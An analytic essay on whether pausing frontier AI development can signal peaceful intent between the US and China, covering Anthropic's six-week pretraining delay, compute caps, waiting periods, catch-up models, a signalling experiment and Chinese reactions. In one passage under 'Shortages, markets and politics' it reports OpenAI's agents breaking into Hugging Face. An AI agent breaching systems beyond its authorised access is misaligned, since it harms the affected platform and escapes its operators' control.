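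Amodei did not present any of this as reassurance for China. An earlier essay, which the new one summarises, put talks with China on AI safety alongside "holding the line on export controls". The delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment, whatever China does. Amodei hopes to influence American lawmakers and other AI companies, which he thinks copy good practices when they compete for staff and customers.

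One company's delay may not slow US AI progress. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic delayed, a competitor could reach the next level of capability at about the time Anthropic would have.

### How much time each step gives up

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI progress. The delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

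The waiting periods have a larger effect. Lifland estimated how long they would delay two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could still use minor upgrades immediately.

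Six weeks without pretraining causes so little delay because most research continues. Final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research and development computing power, according to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, although that figure rests mainly on one company in one year. The chips set aside for the run can do other work during the pause, and the run can then start with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, delays every generation of AI. Each model arrives late and can't be used to build the next until its own waiting period ends, so the second milestone slips about twice as far as the first.

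A halt to all research would slow progress far more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that the government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies then couldn't train any models, though they might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would still find more efficient ways to run existing models. Such a halt would give up nearly a day of progress for each day it lasted, while Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay gives up less than two hours.

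AI Futures Project also describes a stricter waiting period, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. It would matter most if AI began to improve very quickly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap on research computing slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. Elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two.

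### What a compute cap limits

A cap on each training run is fairly easy to police, because a very large run would be hard to disguise. But a company could keep experimenting with better methods and build a more capable model each year without exceeding the cap. felipecalerof therefore treats a cap per run as a backstop to a cap on all research.

A research cap also covers the experiments that produce better methods. It is harder to police because these experiments are many small jobs. A company could label some of them as customer service, or split itself into several companies, each with its own cap.

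Computing power that a company stops using to make AI more capable can still be put to other uses. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an unrestricted company spends about two thirds of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. When it cuts the share for making AI more capable to a fifth, the share for customers rises to 51%, and safeguards and safety research also get more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year would be long enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

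The cap might cost companies little money, since they can use chips taken from research to serve paying customers. The industry is already short of computing power, as felipecalerof notes, so the companies would probably find buyers. A state could therefore give up a year of progress without the financial loss that observers might expect from a serious sacrifice.

Companies could lift a cap almost as quickly as they could reassign their chips, unless a legislature had to repeal it first. They would also have more chips by then. If a company's stock of chips doubled every six months, as computing power does in Gan's model, then after about 13 months the 15% allowed for research would provide as much computing power as the two thirds used before the cap. Ending the cap could then increase research computing power more than fourfold.

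AI Futures Project calls this surplus "dry tinder". According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it leads to a burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. felipecalerof points out that a cap lasting several years might slow the surplus's growth by reducing demand for chips. After a cap of a year or two, the extra chips would probably let a state win back some of the time it gave up, which would make the cap easier for a greedy state to imitate, as with other reversible steps.

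A limit on the growth of computing power would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a doubling that had taken four months would take eight. But the model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, a possibility that many advocates of a slowdown fear.

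### What a greedy state would pay

Suppose again that a greedy American government values dominating China at 100, and that each month of delay lowers its chance of doing so by two percentage points. It would lose 0.2 in expected value from a three-day delay, about 2 from four weeks, 10 from five months and 24 from a year. A benign government would lose none of this. If the greedy government expected to gain 15 by winning China's trust, it would accept every delay except the year-long one.

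Even a 15% research cap, which might cause such a delay, may not deter a government that wants to dominate China, because that government cares about its position relative to China. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine units of computing power for China's one. Under the cap, American research could use 15% of the nine units, or 1.35. If China had no cap and spent two thirds of its unit on research, it would use 0.67, about half as much. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies do not. Three equal American companies would then have 0.45 units each for research, less than China's 0.67.

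Capping both countries at the same amount of compute would remove much more of the American advantage. It would therefore be better evidence of peaceful intent, but it would also let China catch up.

The United States could instead stop building data centres. This would limit the advantage that Parrack considers most important, and new construction would take time if the government changed its mind. felipecalerof opposes such a moratorium because it would restrict customers as much as research, along with specialised, low-risk scientific systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. From a rival's point of view, though, a greedy leader would have more reason to refuse this step than a delay in training.

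Until AI does much of AI research, a state gives up little by observing a waiting period, so a greedy state could adopt one early, gain some trust, and abandon it when it started to matter.

Some pauses may even appeal more to a greedy state than to a benign one. AI Futures Project argues that American pacing would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If the United States used the time to improve its security, it might have a larger lead when AI surpasses people. A greedy government would value that lead more than a benign one would. If 90% of greedy governments and 70% of benign ones would make such a pause, a rival with a trust of 0.5 should lower it to about 0.44 after seeing one.

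### Fear of AI and peaceful aims

A greedy state may also pause because it fears losing control of its own AI. Suppose half of all governments have this fear, and it is equally common among benign and greedy ones. If 80% of the fearful governments would pause and only 10% of the others, a rival that sees a government pause should raise its estimate of the chance that the government is fearful from 50% to 89%, but should not change its estimate of the chance that the government is benign.

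Amodei favours a type of limit that would be especially hard for a rival to interpret. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is more "enthusiastic" about blocking new models until safeguards improve than about limiting computing power. A government that adopted this rule would lift the block when it thought its AI was safe, so a rival would learn mainly how worried the government had been.

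Beijing could still use that information. A government that fears AI may keep to a joint limit even if it would otherwise like to dominate its rival, at least until safety research eases its fear.

To show peaceful aims, a state would have to give up something it would not give up just because it feared losing control of AI. As Parrack notes, a country with more computing power can run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. A fearful but greedy government might stop training new models while still putting existing ones into its armed forces. Limits on that military use would reveal more about its aims than a pause in training.

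### Shortages, markets and politics

A state or company may also pause because it has little choice. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A foreign government that noticed only the pause could have mistaken an emergency for restraint. A country short of chips might also promise not to train models it could not train anyway.

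Commerce and politics make Anthropic's motives harder to judge. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company, though it may not explain the rise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. Safety campaigners were also putting pressure on the company, and more than 100 of them had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut.

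Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that are not obvious. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, but readers outside the company could not tell who was right.

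### What a rival can see

Foreign governments learned of Anthropic's delay from an essay, and some news coverage made it unclear what had been delayed. The six-week delay was to training, but Johnson described it as a delay to the model's public release, and Nolan's headline also referred to a release. Anthropic had separately paused some releases while it improved its filters against misuse. A rival that relied on these news reports could think Anthropic had finished a powerful model and was keeping it to itself, which would be more alarming than a delay in building one.

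A waiting period is even harder to observe, because it concerns which models a company's own staff use. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every limit on AI research faces this difficulty, since a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. To prepare a report, a company would record every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and add up the hours.

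Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on their proposal's website that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company under a 15% cap could still do 40% more research than it reported.

Beijing would also have to trust the auditors. A state has more ways than a company to tamper with the evidence, so AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to need stronger verification tools, such as devices that monitor the data moving between chips. Until such tools exist, the most visible step is probably to stop building data centres, which other countries could check by satellite.

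The table compares steps that an American government might apply to the whole industry. The last column assumes that the United States keeps its large advantage in computing power and that China does not slow down.

| Step | Likely cost | How easily the US could reverse it | What China could see | How easily a greedy US government could mimic a benign one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days of progress | Very easily | Little beyond the announcement | Very easily |
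| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 to the second | Very easily | Almost nothing without company records | Very easily |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5–5 to the second | Easily, unless a law requires it | Almost nothing without company records | Easily at first, less so once AI does most AI research |
| Cap on each training run | Depends on the level; better methods reduce it over time | Easily, and later runs could be much larger | Perhaps very large runs | Fairly easily |
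| 15% cap on research computing | Roughly a year, but perhaps little money | Easily, with more chips than before | Little without strong audits | Fairly easily, if it keeps more research computing than China |
| Halt to all research that makes AI more capable | Nearly a day of progress per day | Quickly, though it might not regain its lead | Some signs, such as a lack of new models | With difficulty if the halt is long |
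| Halt in building data centres | Less computing power for customers and research alike | Slowly, because construction takes time | A great deal | With difficulty, because it limits the main American advantage |

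## How far a pause exposes the state that makes it

A state that pauses while its rival keeps working gives up part of its lead every day. The danger depends on the rival's catch-up time, which is how long it would need at full speed to reach a leader that has stopped. This gives the word "reckless" a usable meaning. A pause is reckless if:

pause length + time to notice that the rival has not followed + time to restart > catch-up time − safety margin

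Suppose the rival needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader needs two months to notice that the rival is still racing and one month to restart. If the leader wants a safety margin of two months, it can pause for up to seven months. If the rival needs only 4.4 months, any pause is too risky by this standard, because noticing, restarting and the margin already add up to five months.

The test is cautious because it assumes that the leader keeps its word for the whole pause and only then finds out what its rival did. A leader that will resume on a fixed date regardless can leave out the time needed to notice what its rival is doing. If the leader instead watches from the first day and is willing to end the pause early, it has to count only the time needed to notice and restart.

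The safety margin has to cover possibly large mistakes about the rival. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or copying secret methods. No pause schedule can allow for that, so a state with poor security may be exposed whether it pauses or not.

### How a follower closes the gap

Gan models a leader and a follower during a period that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

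follower's monthly progress = own research + (diffusion rate × remaining gap)

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Suppose the leader stops when the gap is 100 units and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
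| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At its initial speed it would need only six, but it slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, and it has to make the remaining progress mostly through its own slower research.

In Gan's full model, the follower also does research faster as it installs more chips and as better AI helps with the work. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

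### What the 12 months rest on

The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model are inputs from AI Futures Project, which estimated in August 2026 that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 81% is the amount of diffusion Gan calculated would be needed for both estimates to hold, and nobody has measured it.

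More recent estimates of the lead are similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months. But a small error in estimating the lead can greatly change how long the follower would take to catch up. With the same research speed and diffusion rate, the follower in the table above would have caught up in about eight months if it had been five months behind instead of six, and in about 20 months if it had been seven months behind.

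The answer also depends on how much the follower relies on copying. Gan keeps the six-month lag but replaces diffusion with stronger research by the follower. The last column below applies the recklessness test, again allowing two months to notice, one month to restart and a two-month margin.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Catch-up time in months | Longest pause that passes the test |
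|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 7.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 4.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.0 month |
| None, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | None |

A follower in the fourth row makes the same progress as the leader, six months later. A follower with as much computing power as the leader makes that progress faster, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A complete six-week halt would be reckless in the last two rows.

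China has much less computing power than the United States, but it may be stronger than Gan's follower, whose research goes only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one and Parrack at nine to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is also a ratio of roughly seven to one.

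In Gan's model, a quarter of the computing power gives half the research speed. If Chinese researchers used their chips as well as American researchers use theirs, a seventh to a ninth of the computing power would give them about 0.38 to 0.33 of the American speed. That falls between the second and third rows, so China would need roughly eight months to catch up. The longest pause that passes the test would then be about three months instead of seven.

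### Slowing down and being overtaken

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can protect its lead with little research. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, because diffusion stops once the gap is gone. In the full model, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If the follower's research ran at a third of the leader's speed, the leader would need to spend about 5.6% by the same formula. Both figures are well below the 15% research cap that Larsen and Dean discuss.

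But a leader can stay ahead and still have very little time to react. If it spends 5% of its computing power on research, the time its rival would need to catch up falls to 4.5 months at the lowest point. At 2.5% it falls to 2.9 months, and at 0.86% to almost nothing. A government with a research cap should therefore keep checking how quickly its rival could catch up, because still being ahead doesn't show that it is safe.

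A leader that is overtaken may also recover. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while its follower races. The follower pulls ahead, but the leader finishes first, at month 39.6, because it restarts with many more chips and the follower, once ahead, has no one to copy. According to Parrack, if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

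On this view, the recklessness test may be too strict. It is about right if a rival could do serious harm with a brief lead, for example by attacking the leader's data centres before they restarted. It may be too lenient if the rival's research is strong, since the leader might never regain the lead.

### Rules that raise the risk when a rival races on

A state can pause and stay ahead of its rival, but an accident in the rival's laboratories could still endanger the world. Gan estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe. The scenario assumes that an American programme at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing one by itself, and that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate.

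| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the other's danger | Part that comes from the follower | Chance if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves research computing to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and gives all its computing to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
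| Spends 5% of its computing on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |

The last two rules make the leader's own programme safer, and without a rival they would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But they raise the total chance of catastrophe when a rival is racing, because both slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up and has equally powerful AI but knows less about how to control it.

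Gan's results raise doubts about some current proposals. The last rule is a form of the waiting period, and the risk ceiling resembles the safety assessments that AI Futures Project described in August as the ideal form of regulation. AI Futures Project wanted to slow down late because extra time helps most then. Gan's results suggest that slowing down late works well when two countries do it together but may be a mistake for a country acting alone. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they depend on Gan's choice of risk levels and on the particular version of each rule.

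In this model, most of the benefit of a pause comes from moving the freed chips to safety research. A 12-month halt leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if the leader does this, but a 71% chance if it uses the chips only to serve customers.

Even the 29% depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side, perhaps through what Gan calls "a defensive intervention". If the United States could do this to China, it would have something close to the decisive advantage that China fears. Without the assumption, the chance of catastrophe after the same halt is 94%. It falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, so a leader that pauses alone has a strong reason to share its safety research.

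### Converting the separating range into months

Kydd's game gives the size of a separating step as a fraction of what is at stake in a later agreement. For illustration only, we can convert this into months by assuming that letting a rival catch up completely would be as bad as having it betray that agreement. With Gan's baseline, 12 months of exposure then corresponds to an α of 1.

| Trust (t) | Separating range for α | Months of exposure |
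|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 2.4 to 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 4.8 to 8 |

A six-week halt to all American AI research would have an α of about 0.12. That is too small to separate the two kinds of government at either level of trust, so a greedy government would also be willing to halt. The halt would separate them only if trust were between about 5% and 6%. Anthropic's six-week delay put far less at stake than a national halt would.

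The time to notice and restart also counts as exposure if the leader stays paused in the meantime. Suppose these take three months, as before. At a trust of 0.2, a pause of roughly two to five months would fall within the separating range and under the recklessness test's limit of seven. At a trust of 0.1, the three months would use up the whole range, leaving no room for even a one-day pause. Better intelligence about the rival would therefore give a distrustful government more choice of pauses and make each one safer.

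The conversion is rough, partly because diffusion is fastest at the start of a pause, so the lead shrinks more in the early months than in later ones. In the constant-speed example, the follower closes 21% of the gap in the first six weeks. If α were measured by the share of the gap closed instead of by time, that six-week halt would have an α of 0.21 and would fall inside the separating range for a trust of 0.1.

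The range also assumes the leader can never recover what it loses. If it could recover half, the minimum at a trust of 0.2 would rise from 4.8 months to 8. A government might also think being caught is much less serious, or much more serious, than being betrayed in a later agreement.

Before it pauses, a leader can lengthen the time its rival would need to catch up. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, which better security might achieve, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through export controls, raises it to 13.5. But a pause of the same length is then less risky, so a greedy government could imitate it more easily. A government that improves its security first should plan a longer pause if it also wants to convince its rival.

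### Whether the exposure is worth accepting

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states would get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want more time, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes there that pacing does not mean halting training.

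On Gan's baseline, a complete one-year halt would give China all the time it needs to catch up, and a two-year halt would give it far more. An extra year or two would therefore have to come from slower progress or from an agreement that includes China. AI Futures Project also thinks American pacing alone could gain about a year at most.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives more weight to loss of control. Some people accept that humanity might not survive without a slowdown but still oppose one. Carlsmith thinks their position in such cases amounts to "our plan is to die". Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a state slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race". The recklessness test marks roughly where a state goes from burning a lead to dropping out.

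In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes to build it. A country that expects its rival to rush should therefore rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice even without an enforceable agreement.

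The less a government would lose if it paused and its rival didn't follow, the less sure it needs to be that the rival will. Using the same numbers, suppose a government values a future that it leads at 1, one that its rival leads at 0.3, and a shared one at 0.65. Allowing for the chance of extinction, winning the race is worth 0.5, losing it is worth 0.12, and mutual restraint is worth 0.585. If a failed pause meant losing the race, the government should pause only if it thought its rival was at least 82% likely to follow. If it could restart in time and lose only a little, so that a failed pause was worth 0.48, a 19% chance would be enough.

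Carlsmith does not conclude that restraint is always right, because it can concentrate power and give authoritarian regimes an advantage. As people learn more, these drawbacks might outweigh the benefits even while a serious danger from AI remains. Parrack thinks moderate slowing has only a small downside, since a steadier pace might avoid safety failures like OpenAI's, which have set that company back by weeks to months.

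Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. If the government in the example thought that building superintelligence first carried less than about a 42% chance of extinction, it would prefer to go ahead even if its rival were certain to hold back. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", although he thinks developers have to slow down to make those choices well.

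## Whether observers learn from restraint as the theory says

A government that pauses AI development accepts some risk in the hope that its rival will trust it more. In Kydd's model, a rational rival will trust it more whenever the first step is the right size. Yoder and Haynes paid real people to play the game to test whether they would respond the same way.

### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Each session had 24 to 43 games between randomly chosen partners. At the start of each game, the software assigned each player to be benign or greedy and showed the assignment only to that player.

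In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both held back, $0.67 for racing while the partner held back, $0.33 if both raced, and nothing for holding back while the partner raced. For a greedy player, the first two amounts were swapped. These are Kydd's payoffs rescaled to start at zero, so nobody could lose money. First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by α, which took six values from 0.2 to 2.

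Players knew the stakes and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After seeing the partner's first move, they guessed whether the partner was benign or greedy and said how sure they were. A correct guess earned them $0.50. Their answers show how much one act of restraint changed their beliefs.

The experiment tested the model under favourable conditions. With the numbers used, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Players also saw each other's moves perfectly. Even the lowest level of trust in the experiment, one third, may be well above the trust between Washington and Beijing.

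### Medium stakes worked best, but not very well

Benign players held back about equally often at an α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Greedy players became much less willing to hold back as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Restraint at higher stakes was therefore better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who held back at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Partners trusted players more after restraint at high stakes than at low stakes.

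But benign players were also less willing to take the risk when the stakes were high. Across all levels of trust, benign pairs cooperated in the second round most often at an α of 0.6, where only just over 40% did.

| Situation | Model's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign pairs cooperate in round 2 (trust 2/3, α = 1) | 100% | 54%, the highest rate in the experiment |
| Benign pairs cooperate in round 2 (trust 1/3, α = 0.8 or 1) | 100% | 20–40% |
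| Benign players hold back in round 1 when it would pay on average | 100% | 57% |

Low trust led to more failures than Kydd's model predicts. His range narrows as trust falls, so some failures are expected. But at a trust of one third, an α of 0.8 or 1 is inside the range, and most benign pairs still ended up in conflict.

Some benign players lost money by racing out of caution. At a trust of two thirds and an α of 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from holding back in the first round and $0.65 from racing. Yoder and Haynes think many of those who raced assumed the worst about their partners. After seeing a partner hold back, benign players who had raced increased their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for those who had held back themselves. The players who had raced were also less likely to guess their partner's motives correctly (65%, compared with 79%).

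"Assuming the worst" may be too strong. A rise of 0.19 would raise a player's trust from one third to just over one half, which in theory is enough for the player to cooperate in the second round. These players did learn from their partners' restraint. Their larger failure was not showing restraint themselves, perhaps partly because they disliked risk. Their behaviour hardly changed with practice during a session.

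### How hesitation changes the right size of step

Kydd's range assumes that every benign state takes any step worth taking. The rough extension below, which is not part of the published study, shows what happens if some hesitate. It sets trust at one third throughout and assumes that some benign rivals race in the first round, and that some of those that hold back then race in the second.

| Benign rivals that hold back in round 1 | Share of those that hold back again in round 2 | Smallest step a greedy state refuses (α) | Largest step a benign state accepts (α) |
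|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

When benign states hesitate, a mimic is less likely to find a trusting victim, so a smaller step is enough to deter it. But a benign state also has less to gain by holding back, and the largest step it will accept falls even faster. In the last row, no step works, because a greedy state would also take any step that a benign state would accept.

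This may explain why, in Yoder and Haynes's preliminary trials, which all involved low trust, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the model predicts. A government that used Kydd's formula to set the length of a pause might make it too long.

### Evidence from other experiments

Experiments on other signals also suggest that receivers are hard to persuade. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports gaps between how senders use costly signals and how receivers respond to them. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun asked members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who had least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds after a costly signal, so opinions moved further apart. An American pause might likewise persuade only those Chinese analysts who already favour cooperation.

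Voters may also punish a leader who breaks an assurance. In a 2015 survey experiment by Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace, Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. They disapproved even more of one who made a threat and backed down. Some voters might object if a president abandoned an AI pause. In a September 2026 poll, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But people who want slower AI for their own safety may not care whether their government keeps a promise to China.

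None of these participants were government leaders. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials are probably more rational and experienced than students, and so would behave more as the model predicts. They also cite a 2006 study in which military officers and students made significantly different choices. But a student in these experiments has about a dollar at stake and can read the odds on a screen, while officials disagree about the odds and may think their country's survival depends on judging them correctly. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that larger sacrifices are more convincing, but poor evidence of how much a given pause would persuade the Chinese government.

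### Three attempts at military reassurance

The historical evidence on how governments interpret restraint comes from only a few cases, three of which Montgomery discusses. In 1906 Britain, which had the strongest navy, cut its battleship programme and then offered to cut further if others did the same. German leaders suspected an attempt to preserve Britain's lead, and in 1908 Germany sped up its own shipbuilding. Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by about two million men between 1955 and 1958, but American officials thought he was moving workers into the economy and relying more on nuclear weapons. In 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops. It was only a quarter as large as Khrushchev's but more convincing, because it included thousands of tanks that the Soviet Union would have needed to invade Western Europe, and because a treaty signed the year before had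 already committed him to destroying more than twice as many missiles as the United States. How much a cut reassured others apparently depended less on the number of soldiers than on whether it took away the means of attack.

### How Beijing reads American calls to slow down

In 2026, many Chinese observers responded to American talk of an AI slowdown much as Germany had to the British offer. Amodei's essay of 12 September asked leading laboratories to slow down, but also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to restrict remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the proposal "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly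 trying to widen the American lead.

Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy. But Trump had opposed a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, according to Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026).

The essay gave Chinese readers some reason for suspicion. As Guancha reports, Amodei wanted any near-term slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. Even a greedy American government could accept a slowdown on those terms.

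Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still speeding up work on new models and adding computing power. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua, whom Qi quotes, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

Signalling theory predicts these reactions to words that require no sacrifice. Anthropic's delay in November went slightly against Ma's prediction, but Anthropic lost only a few days of progress, so Ma had little reason to change his mind. A long national pause would be a better test.

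Some Chinese commentators also distrust the inspections that might reduce the need for trust. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026) compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the guest risked being killed. On this view, the United States could call China irresponsible for refusing to join, but if China joined, the monitoring of computing power and outside testing of models could turn American industry standards into rules that limit China's ability to catch up. An offer of inspections would not reassure a government that thought this way unless that government helped write the rules.

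Suspicion of American motives can coexist with fear of AI. Chinese experts warn in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) that the winner of a race could not escape AI's dangers. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, has called for more dialogue, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026).

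*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, gave two reasons for continuing to race. Liu believed that other companies would build the same systems anyway, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. An American pause would weaken the first reason but not the second.

All of this is public comment, some of it from ministries and state media. Beijing might dismiss American restraint in public even if it privately found it encouraging, because appearing unconvinced lets it ask for more restraint.

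### How Washington reads Chinese calls for safeguards

Chinese leaders have called for restraint too. In July, Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control" but warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). He urged safeguards again at the White House in September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026) and in Shenzhen in November. China has also persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

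American officials have their own reasons to doubt these appeals. Rules that slow the leader would benefit a country that is behind, and a new organisation headquartered in Shanghai would give China more influence, so even a greedy Chinese government would be happy to propose both.

Trump has mostly given a different reason for refusing to cooperate. He said on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi to govern AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese competitors. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, contrasted this position with progress at the two leaders' summit.

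These remarks describe the American lead as something to protect from cooperation, which a greedy government would be more likely to do than a benign one. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to lower their trust a little. But the remarks do not show that the Trump administration is greedy, because a benign government that distrusted China might also want to keep its lead.

Observers would also have to decide which American statements to believe. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American and Chinese governments were discussing limits while Trump rejected them in public. On the day he ruled out working with Xi, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).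 In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but afterwards he spoke favourably of "minimum guardrails".

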